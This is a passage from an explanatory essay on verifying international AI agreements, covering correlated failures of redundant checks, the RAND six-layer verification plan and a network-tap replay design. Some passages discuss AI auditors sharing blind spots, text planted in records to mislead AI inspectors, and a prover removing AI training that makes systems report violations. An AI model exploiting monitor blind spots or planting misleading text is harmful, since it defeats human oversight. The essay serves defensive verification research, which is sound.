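The extra programs still improved reliability. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) point out that systems of three programs, taking a majority vote, were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs. In Knight and Leveson's own figures, single programs failed on an average of 7 inputs in 10,000, and three-program systems on 4 in 100,000. If the programs had failed independently, the three-program systems would have failed on about one input in a million, so the actual rate was dozens of times higher. Some three-program systems were also less reliable than some single programs.

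### The argument over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a leading advocate of N-version programming, attacked the experiment, as did three former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. They said that it measured only the quality of casual classroom programming, and that the problem was too small, the testing inadequate and the rules for keeping programmers apart too loose. They pointed to a UCLA experiment with six programs, where the 82 faults found before acceptance included only one identical pair.

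In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), Knight and Leveson answered that their critics' count of identical faults doesn't show how often programs fail together, because faults that look quite unrelated can make programs fail on the same input. They added that UCLA had published no test of independence, and that its 64-page specification dictated many of the algorithms, which left the programmers little room to differ. In response to criticism of their use of students, they noted that one participant with more than ten years of professional experience had written a program whose failures coincided with those of a program by a student with none.

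Verification checks can also fail together without sharing a fault. A violation goes unnoticed if a network tap and an inspector both miss it, even if for different reasons.

Knight and Leveson had the stronger case on the narrow question of independence. A NASA-led group that included Kelly tested 20 programs from four universities in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, and also rejected independence. It is less clear how far the result extends. Knight and Leveson said that it might not hold for other applications, and the programs in all these experiments were small. A later paper by Cai, Lyu and Vouk, *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, still called the correlation of faults a debatable topic.

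### Some cases are hard for everyone

In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) had already explained how programs written in complete isolation could fail together. Some inputs are simply harder than others. The same reasoning applies to checks. Let θ(x) be the chance that a check misses a violation of type x, averaged over all the checks that a team might have built. Two separately built checks then both miss that violation with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all the violations that might occur gives

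P(both miss) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

Here E means the average. The first term on the right is the square of the average miss rate, which is the value expected if the checks failed independently. The second is the variance, which measures how much the difficulty differs from case to case. It is never negative, and it is zero only if every case is equally hard.

Suppose that 10% of violations are hard to detect, and that any check misses 90% of those and 10% of the rest. The average miss rate is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%, so if two checks failed independently, both would miss 0.18², or about 3.2%, of violations. The true figure is 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1², or 9%.

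Although the two checks have not influenced each other, once the first has missed a violation, the chance that the violation is hard to detect rises from 10% to 50%. The chance that the second check also misses it therefore rises from 18% to 50%.

A prover that can work out which violations are hard to detect will pick one of those, and then two checks will both miss it 81% of the time.

| Number of checks | All miss, if independent | All miss, violations arising at random | All miss, prover picks a hard case |
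|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 18% | 90% |
| 2 | 3.2% | 9.0% | 81% |
| 5 | 0.02% | 5.9% | 59% |
| 10 | under 0.0001% | 3.5% | 35% |

The verifier would need 22 such checks to have a 90% chance of catching this prover. Eckhardt and Lee give a milder example with no adversary, in which it takes 17 programs to reach the failure rate that five would reach if they failed independently.

The model explains why failures coincide, but a verifier can't use it to work out how large the variance is in a particular system. Littlewood and colleagues note that measuring the difficulty of even one case would require testing many separately built versions on it. They conclude that developers have to measure a combined system's reliability and can't calculate it from the reliability of its parts.

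### Checks with different weaknesses

Separate teams that use similar methods tend to struggle with the same cases. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, considered what would happen if the teams had to use different methods. Each method then has its own pattern of difficulty, θA or θB, and the formula becomes

P(both miss) = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

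The last term, the covariance, is positive if the same cases are hard for both methods, and negative if each method tends to work well on cases where the other works poorly. Two methods with negative covariance are less likely to both miss a violation than two independent methods with the same individual miss rates.

Suppose that, in the example above, the second check has trouble with a different 10% of violations. Each check still misses 18% on average, but only 2.6% of violations now escape both, slightly less than if the checks were independent. The improvement is much greater against a prover that chooses its violation, because its best choice now escapes both checks 9% of the time instead of 81%.

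Separately built checks can fail together, which is a good reason to combine checks that depend on different kinds of evidence. Two electricity meters from different manufacturers will both have trouble detecting a forbidden training run hidden among permitted ones. An interview might expose it, because the engineers know what the job was for. Interviews would work badly on a small team of loyal staff, but the staff's loyalty wouldn't affect the meter readings.

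In *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, Littlewood shows that hardware built to deliberately different designs could also, in theory, fail together less often than if the failures were independent. This would require methods with opposite weaknesses, so that their failures have negative covariance. Littlewood and colleagues see no way at present to justify assuming this in a real application. They also warn against choosing a method only because it is different, since a good method paired with a much weaker one can do worse than two versions built with the good method.

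Keeping teams apart also has a drawback. Airbus used deliberately different software in the A320, but Boeing decided against it for the 777 because it would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, and that communication helps catch mistakes in the requirements. A verifier has a similar choice. Analysts who never compare notes can't pass on their errors, but they may miss a violation if each has only half of the evidence needed to recognise it.

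### A ceiling on detection

Even very different checks can fail from the same cause. In 1989, the tail engine of a DC-10 airliner broke apart in flight, and the fragments disabled all three hydraulic systems that the pilots needed to steer. Each system had its own pumps and fluid, and aviation experts had considered a triple failure impossible.

Suppose that a shared cause blinds every check 5% of the time, and that for the rest of the time each check independently catches 30% of violations. The detection probability with n checks is then

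p = 0.95 × (1 − 0.7^n)

Five checks give a 79% chance of detection, ten give 92% and twenty give 94.9%. Adding more checks can never raise the chance above 95%, which is below the 97% needed to deter a prover that stands to gain a very large prize. A verifier that already has ten checks would gain 2.6 percentage points by adding another ten. It would gain slightly more by reducing the probability of the shared cause from 5% to 2%, which would also raise the ceiling to 98%.

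This assumes that the prover cheats at a random time. If the prover can tell when the checks can't detect cheating, perhaps because it caused the fault, it can wait until then to cheat, and the probability of detection falls to zero.

### How many alarms to wait for

Checks can also raise false alarms, and each added check brings more of them. Suppose five independent checks each have a 2% chance of a false alarm in any month. If a single alarm is enough for an accusation, the verifier will accuse an honest prover in about 10% of months, or more than once a year. If two checks must agree, the rate of false accusations drops to 0.4% of months, or about once in 22 years.

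Requiring two alarms instead of one also lets more violations through. If each of the five checks independently has a 30% chance of detecting a violation, there is an 83% chance of at least one alarm but only a 47% chance of at least two.

The choice between these rules depends on what happens after an alarm. When the two programs on the Swedish railway disagreed, the signals turned red, and the worst result of a false alarm was a delay. An arms control partner has no similarly safe response, and a few false accusations might end the agreement. If violations occur in 1% of months, about 8% of alarms are real under the one-alarm rule, compared with slightly more than half under the two-alarm rule.

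Waiting for checks to agree works especially badly on hard cases. If the prover has found a violation that each check catches only 10% of the time, five checks have an 8% chance of producing at least two alarms, which is worse than one check acting alone. Requiring a majority of the five reduces the chance to less than 1%. Eckhardt and Lee found the same problem in software that takes a majority vote among several versions of a program. If most versions fail on a particular input, adding more versions makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

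A better arrangement is for one alarm to trigger a follow-up check, and for the verifier to make an accusation only if the follow-up confirms the violation. If the follow-up confirms 90% of real violations and mistakenly confirms 2% of false alarms, the verifier catches 75% of violations and makes a false accusation in 0.2% of months. But if the follow-up shares the weaknesses of the checks that raised the alarm, it will dismiss real violations and confirm false alarms. False alarms can also share a cause. For example, a power cut might set off a meter and a network tap together, leaving an honest prover with two alarms to explain.

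### When more guards give less security

Extra checks may also change how people behave, an effect these formulas don't include. The political scientist Scott Sagan made this argument about nuclear sites in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). Experts had urged the US Congress to have more guards posted at the sites after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Sagan warned that this could make them less secure.

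Part of the argument is that each added component makes a system more complex and can bring down all the others. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* explains Sagan's point with aircraft engines. A four-engine plane is less likely than a two-engine plane to lose all power, but more likely to have an engine fire, which can destroy the plane. Adding guards similarly raises the risk of including an insider. If one guard in a hundred secretly works for the attackers, a force of five has a 5% chance of including at least one, and a force of 20 has an 18% chance. In a data centre, every extra monitor adds software that someone could break into.

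Sagan also expected guards to shirk if they thought their colleagues would deal with a problem. An auditor who knows that two other firms will read the same log might read it less carefully. An organisation that feels well protected may also become overconfident and take risks it would otherwise avoid. A government with ten checks might allow its rival larger data centres than it would with three.

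Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that whether adding guards helps depends on how strong these effects are, and that nobody had published data on this. In Sagan's illustration, a single guard is 75% effective and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so six guards are useless. Bunn instead assumed that each additional guard lowers effectiveness by 15% of its current value, which makes six guards about 91% effective as a group. With a reduction of 5%, they are more than 99% effective.

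Having more guards can also help against insiders. A small force may not have enough people to require two guards for every critical task. One traitor is a serious problem among five guards facing three attackers, but probably not among 20.

In *Redundancy and nuclear security* (2004), Apostolakis thought that redundancy in Sagan's sense had little relevance to nuclear security. As Ghaffarzadegan explains the objection, one guard can't necessarily do the whole job, so the others aren't spares. The same is true of many AI checks. Chip records and a network tap each cover only some ways of cheating, so a verifier that treated one as a backup for the other would overestimate its protection.

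Ghaffarzadegan simulated a guard force whose managers hired more people whenever security seemed too low. Security rose at first, but began to fall before it reached the target. The force had grown while the managers' capacity to supervise it had not, and more infiltrators got in. Shirking made this worse. Overconfidence left the site more vulnerable to an infiltrator, though it didn't reduce security directly. The simulation can't show how common any of this is, since its results follow from its assumptions. But it suggests a verifier should expand its vetting of inspectors and equipment as it adds checks.

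The sociologist Charles Perrow went further than Sagan and argued that accidents are inevitable in some complex systems, because added safeguards make those systems even more complex. *Beyond Normal Accidents* (2026) argues that this is too pessimistic because Perrow considered only one engineering remedy, redundancy. Designers can also make a system simpler, which for an AI agreement might mean allowing large training runs at only a few sites.

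Bunn suggested settling the question with evidence from mock attacks, which US nuclear sites already held. Both sides in these exercises carried harmless weapons similar to those used in laser tag. Bunn proposed measuring how a guard force's performance changes with its size, although guards who know that a test is under way are less likely to shirk. An outside team would design the exercises, because guards are unlikely to take seriously the idea that they shirk. An AI verifier could run comparable exercises by arranging mock violations and recording which checks detected them.

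### AI systems as auditors

Such exercises will be especially important if AI systems do some of the auditing. An AI auditor could read far more of a data centre's logs than any team of people, and a verifier could afford to run several. Language models, the kind of AI that powers chatbots, have already revived interest in N-version programming. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that language models have made programs so much cheaper to write that people are experimenting with writing many versions of a program to the same specification.

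Several copies of one model would have the same blind spots. Models from different companies can also share blind spots, because they learn from much of the same text by similar methods. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both got an answer wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models choosing at random among the wrong answers would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

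An auditor looking for violations can often answer only yes or no, so it matters most whether the models miss the same cases. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) measured how much models' mistakes overlap after allowing for their accuracy, and found that the overlap grew as models became more capable. It also found that models acting as judges tended to favour models similar to themselves. This bias could be a serious weakness if a company used AI to write its compliance report and the regulator used a similar model to assess it.

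Both studies used models that are now well behind the best, and neither tested them on detecting violations of an AI agreement. A verifier could measure the overlap in what AI auditors miss by planting violations in a set of records, giving the same records to several auditors, and counting how many violations all of them miss. People trying to fool the auditors should design some of these violations, because a prover would look for ones that every auditor misses.

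## A six-layer proposal for an international AI agreement

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out one of the most detailed plans for combining checks that have different weaknesses. The researchers, most of them at RAND, reviewed earlier proposals, interviewed 18 experts and looked for ways a determined government might evade each check. They arranged the more promising checks in six layers, which they describe as largely independent. Three of the layers monitor the machines, and the other three rely on the people who work with them.

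The plan could be used to check compliance with many rules. States might agree, for example, that nobody may release a powerful model widely before testing whether it would help someone build weapons of mass destruction. Whatever the rule, the verifier first has to establish which models, data and code the prover really used.

The plan covers only projects that use thousands of high-end AI chips for several months. Policing much smaller projects would intrude on ordinary computer owners, because 100 high-end gaming graphics cards have about as much computing power as 33 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips.

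### Four routes for a cheat

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, asks whether a country's declaration is correct and whether it is complete. Baker and colleagues expanded these two questions into four routes that a verifier has to guard.

A prover can make a false declaration, for example by reporting that its chips spent March answering customers' questions when they were training a new model. It can also declare forbidden work truthfully and hope that nobody notices. A company might hand over its real training data without mentioning that it contains banned genetic sequences.

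A prover can also cheat by omission. It can do undeclared work in a known data centre, with logs that cover only part of what the chips did. Or it can use a hidden data centre, which might be one secret building or thousands of chips scattered among small sites.

If the verifier could rule out all four routes, it would know that the prover had not used large-scale computing to break the rules. Some rules require fewer checks. For example, to enforce a cap on the number of chips a country owns, the verifier only has to look for hidden chips, because it doesn't matter what the declared ones are doing.

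Because each layer covers all four routes, a complete one could in principle verify an agreement by itself.

### Three layers that monitor the machines

With chip security features, the prover's own chips record what they run and sign the record. The chips could also be made to need regular permission to keep working, as in Plan A, to deal with hidden data centres. This layer gives the most direct view of the computation, but the verifier has to trust chips that the rival holds and that the rival's companies may have designed.

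Such features have a poor security record. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security component that had a high security certification. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across its own and AMD's security technologies of this kind. Some of the necessary features are already on sale, and the UK AI Security Institute has used them in a pilot with Anthropic to run confidential safety tests. But Baker and colleagues doubt that the current or next generation of chips could withstand an attack by a state. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw once a chip is made, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

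Network taps avoid this problem by using separate devices, which both sides can inspect. They sample the data passing between chips or servers, and the verifier compares it with the work the prover declared. A tap must sit right beside the chips to capture all the traffic. The communications hardware there is proprietary and sometimes shares a package with the chip. Taps farther away are easier to fit, but they miss more traffic and are useless on encrypted traffic unless the prover shares the key. The strongest version therefore needs new hardware as well as better methods of analysis. Cankaya proposes a nearer-term system that would combine taps with replay on computers supplied by both sides.

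The third layer uses analogue sensors, which measure things such as electrical power, temperature and electromagnetic signals. The verifier uses these readings to estimate how much work the chips did in total. It then uses replay to confirm that the prover did the declared work, and subtracts that work from the total. A large remainder suggests that the prover is hiding other work.

This layer's main weakness is imprecision. Chips use different amounts of energy for different kinds of calculation, and their speed depends partly on how well they are cooled. Meta found that training speed for its Llama 3 model varied by 1–2% with the time of day. If the verifier's overall margin of error were 10%, a data centre with 100,000 chips could hide the work of 10,000 chips, far more than the plan is supposed to allow. Power meters already exist, but nobody has fully worked out how to infer the computation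 reliably from their readings. A precise system might also need a sensor for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them.

Neither taps nor sensors can show whether a truthfully declared model is too dangerous, so both layers would also have to include tests of models on separate, trusted computers. Finding hidden data centres under either layer would require tracking samples of chips from the factory until they are destroyed, or putting the chips in sealed servers that stop working unless they have permission.

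### Three layers that rely on people

Large AI projects are hard to keep secret because so many people know about them. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta named 529 to Llama 3 and Google DeepMind named 1,254 to the first Gemini models. These lists probably leave out the builders, maintenance workers and suppliers who might notice a secret data centre.

Whistleblower programmes encourage such people to report violations. When the employer is working with the state, employees may be on camera or using bugged computers, and software that hides the sender of a message can't protect them. Baker and colleagues suggest that the agreement require relevant employees to visit an office secured by the verifier. Every visit would last the same amount of time, so nobody would stand out by staying longer.

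During a visit, employees could read what their company had declared about their project. Representatives of both sides would be in the room but could not see the screen. An engineer who knew of no violation might still notice that the declaration listed the wrong code. The prover could send impostors, but the verifier could check visitors against published research and ask them questions that only someone in that job can answer. An impostor might also decide to reveal the deception.

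The verifier could offer whistleblowers rewards or asylum. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, already pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the fines that their information helps it collect. Whistleblower programmes need no new technology and could start soon, but they may fail if only a small, loyal and closely watched group knows about the violation.

Interviews can also catch people who intend to reveal nothing, because their stories may not match. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that the Chemical Weapons Convention, an arms control treaty, already gives inspectors the right to question staff at the sites they visit. Like whistleblower programmes, interviews could begin quickly, but a well-rehearsed group might lie successfully. The same paper notes that better lie detection would make interviews more credible, but Baker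 and colleagues advise against developing it because a government could easily use it against its own citizens.

National intelligence agencies can recruit spies and break into computers without the prover's help, but treaties can make their work easier. Arms control agreements from SALT I in 1972 to New START in 2010 explicitly allowed each side to use its own monitoring systems, such as satellites, and forbade the other to interfere. For AI, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests also looking for unusual payments for chip rentals or staff.

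Intelligence agencies are already at work, and the IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from them. But outsiders can't easily tell how much an agency is missing or whether it is reporting its findings truthfully. Baker and colleagues think a smaller country might still rely on the United States and China to catch each other cheating, because each has a strong interest in doing so.

Experts disagree about how much to expect from these layers. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider whistleblower programmes and interviews likely to be effective. Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear. Harack and colleagues think personnel checks are less suitable for an agreement to rely on alone, though they could be set up fairly quickly alongside other checks.

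The chance that a whistleblower exposes a secret project depends heavily on how many people know about it and how frightened they are. If 287 people know and each independently has a 1% chance of revealing it, the chance that at least one does is 94%. With 20 people, it is 18%. If the state then punishes a whistleblower severely and everyone else's chance of revealing the project falls to 0.1%, the chance of exposure by the group of 287 falls to 25%.

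AI may make the smaller groups more common by taking over work that engineers now do. But people would probably still build and maintain the data centres, and developers could train AI systems to report violations. The prover could remove that training, though whoever removed it would be one more person who knew the secret.

The people-based layers may matter most when a rule restricts research as well as computation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China restrict both dangerous AI research and large-scale training. Tracking chips helps verify the limits on training, but banned research may need very few chips.

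### The weakest route

Checks on the same route reinforce each other but don't protect other routes. Baker and colleagues argue that a verification system is about as strong as the checks on its least protected route, because the prover can choose where to cheat.

Suppose three independent checks each have a 30% chance of detecting undeclared work in known data centres, which gives them a 66% chance together. Suppose also that a single check has a 20% chance of detecting a hidden data centre. A prover that knows these figures will build a hidden data centre, so the whole system has a 20% chance of catching it. The average of the two routes, 43%, would apply only if the prover chose between them at random.

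Adding a fourth independent 30% check in the known data centres would raise the chance of detection there to 76%, but the chance for the whole system would stay at 20%. Adding a second independent 20% check for hidden data centres would raise the chance of detection to 36%, both for that route and for the whole system.

That improvement could be enough to deter the prover from cheating. In the earlier example, the prover gains 100 if it cheats successfully and loses 300 if caught, so deterrence requires a detection probability above 25%. Cheating brings an average gain of 20 when the detection probability is 20%, and an average loss of 44 when it is 36%.

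The rule is approximate because some routes cost more than others. If the hidden data centre costs an extra 30 to build, the average gain of 20 becomes a loss of 10, and the prover might be deterred without another check. A verifier can also strengthen its defence against a route by making that route more expensive. For instance, a prover that wants to avoid satellites might build under water, but it would have to find one of the few companies that have done this, and the company's staff might talk.

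A prover might also divide a violation between routes to keep each part small. Suppose the agreement forbids secret work on more than 4,000 chips, and each set of checks is designed to detect only work above that limit. The prover could use 3,000 chips in a known data centre and another 3,000 in a hidden one. Baker and colleagues suggest setting the limit for each route at half the overall limit. Here that would be 2,000 chips, so both parts would exceed it.

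The prover also has to work out which route is weakest. The verifier could make this harder by keeping some of its methods secret, while publishing others so that outside experts can look for flaws. That may help against a cautious government, but it would be risky to rely on the prover never finding an unguarded route.

### How independent are the layers?

The case for six layers rests largely on their independence. The layers use different evidence, so a power meter and an interview, for example, are unlikely to fail for the same technical reason. But Baker and colleagues' descriptions show that several layers depend on the same equipment, people or permission.

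| Layer | Prover's chip suppliers | Trusted computing cluster | Honest list of sites | Staff willing to talk | Host state's consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip security features | Heavily | For some tests | Partly | Little | Yes |
| Network taps | Partly | Yes | Yes | Little | Yes |
| Analogue sensors | Partly | Yes | Yes | Little | Yes |
| Whistleblowers | No | No | Partly | Yes | For secure visits |
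| Interviews | No | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Intelligence | No | No | No | Partly | No |

Taps and sensors both need a trusted computing cluster, a small group of machines on which the verifier can analyse confidential data under both sides' supervision. If the prover tampered with the cluster, it might defeat both layers at once. Baker and colleagues also describe only one off-chip way to examine truthfully declared work, which is to test it on separate trusted computers. With that method, the two layers may give little more protection than one. Poor tests would weaken every layer at this step, since even an honest declaration won't help a verifier that can't recognise a dangerous model.

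The proposal by Harack and colleagues has a similar overlap. They suggest running two systems in parallel, one based on security features in the chips and the other on network hardware, so that the verifier need not trust the same components in both. But both systems would send their evidence to the same neutral data centre and rely on inspectors to check that nobody had altered the equipment. Building two neutral data centres, with different suppliers and staff, would make the systems more independent, though each side would then have to worry about leaks from a second site.

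Chip suppliers are another shared cause of failure. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) identifies the main danger from a hostile state as a hidden flaw inserted during chip design or manufacturing, because the flaw could spread through an entire production run. Such a flaw would affect the chip layer, and it could also affect replay if the verifier repeated the prover's calculations on the same type of chip. The verifier can reduce this risk by converting the work to run on its own chips, though this takes more effort.

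If the list of sites were incomplete, the tap and sensor layers would depend on chip tracking or locked servers to guard against hidden data centres. Locks also depend on other layers, because someone must first find the factories and any older chips without locks. Baker and colleagues expect much of that work to rely on satellite images and the people-based layers, so they acknowledge that locked chips are only partly a separate safeguard.

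The most important overlap among the people-based layers is that they all rely on staff. If a government convinces its engineers that a secret project is vital to national survival, they are less likely to report it, admit it in an interview or tell a foreign spy. Intelligence agencies are partly protected from this problem because they can also use satellites and intercepted messages.

The technical layers depend indirectly on the same people. A prover would need help to plant a flaw in a chip, and an expert in chip manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that many people in a company would normally know about a change to an existing design. They count this as an advantage, since whistleblowers can expose attempts to defeat the technical checks. But it also means that the checks are not independent, because if nobody dares to talk, tampering with the hardware also becomes safer.

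Five of the six layers need at least some cooperation from the host state. If the state expelled the verifier, everyone would notice, and the agreement could treat that as a violation. It might do more harm by cooperating badly, for example by delaying visits, declaring parts of a site secret or choosing which employees attend interviews.

These overlaps could greatly reduce the chance of catching a violation. Six independent checks, each with a 30% chance of success, would together have an 88% chance of catching one. If the three people-based checks always succeeded or failed together, they would count as one check, and the total would fall to 76%. If taps and sensors also succeeded or failed with each other, it would fall to 66%. Real overlaps would be less complete, so these figures exaggerate the loss. "Largely independent" seems a fair description of the layers when the threat is ordinary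 technical faults, but too generous when one government controls the sites, the suppliers and the staff.

### How soon the layers could work

Baker and colleagues expect that a capable state could get round the technical layers until research makes substantial progress. They found a plausible answer to every method of cheating they identified, but other people may think of better methods, and many of the answers depend on equipment that nobody has built. They recommend running pilot projects and then having the best available experts, perhaps including intelligence agencies, attack them. They found only small research budgets, with $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one family of secure devices and an expected $2–10 million, announced in 2025, for a wider range of hardware.

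Harack and colleagues think that companies might design, build and install separate monitoring devices in as little as several months of concentrated work, partly because simple devices don't need the most advanced chip factories. They are less certain how hard it would be to use the devices on a large scale, and expect reliable checks on data centres to take a few years. Adding new security features to AI chips would take longer, because manufacturers would have to redesign the chips and then replace enough of the old ones.

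Ansari is more pessimistic. The survey rates 20 hardware methods for monitoring, verifying and enforcing rules, and finds that the ones most needed for an international treaty are generally the least developed. Inspectors can already visit data centres and read electricity meters. But chips that securely count their own calculations, and cryptographic evidence of how a developer trained a model, still need research. Ansari cites an estimate that security features for chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to come into wide use.

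By then, governments may have less control over who makes the chips. Manufacturing is now concentrated in a few companies, but Ansari suggests that this concentration could weaken enough to matter by about 2032, or 2036 on a more optimistic view. These dates are judgements based on published research, but they give governments a reason to begin before agreeing on a treaty.

Giving inspectors more access could make up for some of the missing technology. Scher and Thiergart note that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in. This would be much more intrusive than a remote check, so the difficulty would be getting governments to agree to it rather than developing the technology.

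*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes using exported chips to test methods that might later help verify an international agreement. One method estimates a chip's location from how long it takes to answer trusted computers at known places. The trials could show whether these methods work, but would reveal less about whether China would accept them, because export controls are imposed without its agreement.

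In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a joint US-Chinese paper published in November 2026, Shih, Song and colleagues are more cautious about what states could adopt. They discuss three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. They say the methods vary in maturity and need more research and testing, and they consider how the two countries could develop them in a way that both trust. Joint development wouldn't remove all the overlaps between layers, but it could make each side less suspicious of equipment supplied by the other.

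### What happens after a suspicious result

Even mature checks will sometimes produce suspicious evidence that has an innocent explanation. Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier first ask for clarification, perhaps through a permanent commission of experts from both sides. If doubts remained, the verifier could interview more people or examine more chips at the site. It might then ask to see information that the agreement normally protects and, in an extreme case, demand that the prover switch off its data centres during the investigation.

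The verifier would also have to decide whom to blame, since a company might break the rules without its government's knowledge. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring cloud providers and governments to report violations they could reasonably be expected to discover, and treating failure to report as a sign of complicity. The United States and China don't yet have such reporting requirements to support their planned channel on AI incidents. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need rules requiring domestic companies to report serious incidents.

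### How a verifier could abuse its powers

Each step in an investigation gives the verifier more access, which it could use for purposes other than checking the agreement. A tap could secretly copy valuable models or sabotage the network. Baker and colleagues suggest using identical, simple devices on both sides, letting each side take random samples apart, and keeping the devices off the internet. A list of data centres could help a rival choose military targets, although the United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk when they told each other where their nuclear bases were.

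Whistleblower programmes could become a cover for espionage. A state might reasonably object if a rival offered money and asylum to engineers who knew its most valuable secrets. The two sides could agree in advance on what the verifier may ask, and employees could tell their own government if an interviewer pressed them for more. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests that searches of homes, offices and computers should require a warrant from an international judge appointed with the host country's consent.

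The most dangerous power may be the ability to switch off chips. Whoever renews the chips' permission to run could disable another country's data centres over an unrelated dispute. Ansari thinks many states would refuse to give a foreign government such leverage. One safeguard would require several governments to approve a shutdown. Baker and colleagues describe another, in which the prover's own machines would renew the permission while the verifier monitored them. The verifier could then see which chips were in use without being able to turn them off.

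Governments could also abuse these systems at home. Ansari cites warnings that corrupt or oppressive officials could misuse chip registries, and that large AI companies might influence the rules to keep out competitors. Limiting the agreement to very large projects would protect most researchers and businesses, but it would still concentrate much information about the most powerful AI systems in a few hands.

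Safeguards can make the checks less informative. A trusted computer that tells the verifier only whether a project passed or failed can leak very little, but the verifier gets no explanation when the result is doubtful. A few extra kilobytes of output might settle the question, but Baker and colleagues warn that they might also reveal a company's algorithms.

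## Checking what runs inside a declared data centre

A pass-or-fail answer is useful to a verifier only if the verifier has reason to believe it, and a prover will allow the check only if it reveals nothing else. Cankaya has proposed a system, still a working draft, that is designed to meet both conditions with equipment technicians could add to existing data centres. Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10% of the price of the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%, and to be ready in weeks or months instead of years.

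### From a customer's question to a verdict

Suppose a customer sends a question to a chatbot. The question travels along a fibre-optic cable to a group of perhaps a few hundred chips, which run the model and send the answer back along the same cable. The design assumes that this cable is the group's only connection to the outside, so guards, cameras and sensors have to make sure there is no other.

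A network tap on the cable picks up the question and the answer in a stream that also contains file transfers, maintenance work and other customers' traffic. The tap doesn't interpret the stream. It divides it into blocks and calculates a hash of each one, a short string of characters that would be completely different if anyone changed a single letter of the data. In practice, nobody can recover the data from the hash. The hash therefore serves as a commitment. The verifier learns nothing about the conversation from it, but the prover can't later substitute a more innocent conversation.

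Only the hashes go to the verifier. The prover keeps the data, along with a manifest that lists what each stretch of traffic was. For example, the manifest might list one run of hashes as covering the answer to a customer's request and the next run as covering a file download.

Later, the verifier picks a random sample of hashes to check. If the customer's answer is in the sample, the prover has to send the original data into an isolated room inside the data centre, together with the technical details needed to repeat the work. Computers in the room hash the data again to confirm that it matches the commitment. They then run the declared model on the same question and check that it gives the same answer. Finally, they check whether the agreement allows the work, for example whether the model is on an approved list.

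If everything is in order, the room releases only a confirmation that those hashes passed. If the work broke a rule, the result could also identify the hashes of the suspicious data. A prover that can't produce the data, or produces data with the wrong hash, fails outright. If a replay gives a different answer, the two sides would have to investigate, because the prover may have lied about the model or a machine may have made a mistake.

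The verifier can also re-examine old records as inspection software improves. A prover that hides something today would have to guess what that software will detect several years from now.

Checking whether the work was allowed is the least settled part. Comparing a model with an approved list is mechanical, but deciding whether a conversation helped someone to plan a fraud takes judgement. Cankaya expects AI inspectors to do much of this. They would have to resist text planted in the records to mislead them, and the same text might mislead several inspectors based on similar models.

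Training involves heavier traffic between groups of chips, so the verifier would have to either treat the whole cluster as one group, with taps only around the outside, or tap the much busier cables within it. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* leaves open whether simple optical parts can copy traffic from those busier cables without weakening the signal too much, and whether factories could make enough taps in time.

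### Getting the same answer twice

Replay works best if it reproduces the original answer exactly, but rounding can prevent this. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends on the type of chip, the software, how the model is divided among the chips, and how many requests they process at once. A tiny difference can occasionally change which word the model produces. If the verifier has to accept such mismatches, a prover could hide information in them.

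Cankaya (2026) argues in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* that the verifier need not tolerate small differences in results. Popular programs for running models already give identical results under identical conditions, so the prover only has to record the conditions. Most of these stay fixed from one request to the next, except the number of requests in each batch, which the prover can record as a single number.

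The verifier can then imitate the prover's rounding in software, even on different chips. Cankaya has done this for Qwen3 4B, a small language model, using a program that was not written for speed. Doing the same for a frontier model would take more engineering. How fast the replay must be depends mainly on how many requests the verifier wants to check.

### Why neither side has to trust the other's chips

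The computers in the isolated room handle some of the prover's most valuable secrets and also determine whether it has cheated. The prover won't want the verifier's machines to do this alone, and the verifier won't accept a verdict from the prover's. Using a chip that both sides have inspected would not reliably solve this problem. Researchers have shown that a saboteur can alter a chip just by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, without adding a component or changing the layout. Such a change is almost impossible to find, even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

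Cankaya's solution is for each side to bring its own machines. The room would contain at least three sets of computers, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party, with hardware and software from different suppliers. All of them would receive the same data and work out the result separately, and nothing would leave the room unless the results matched.

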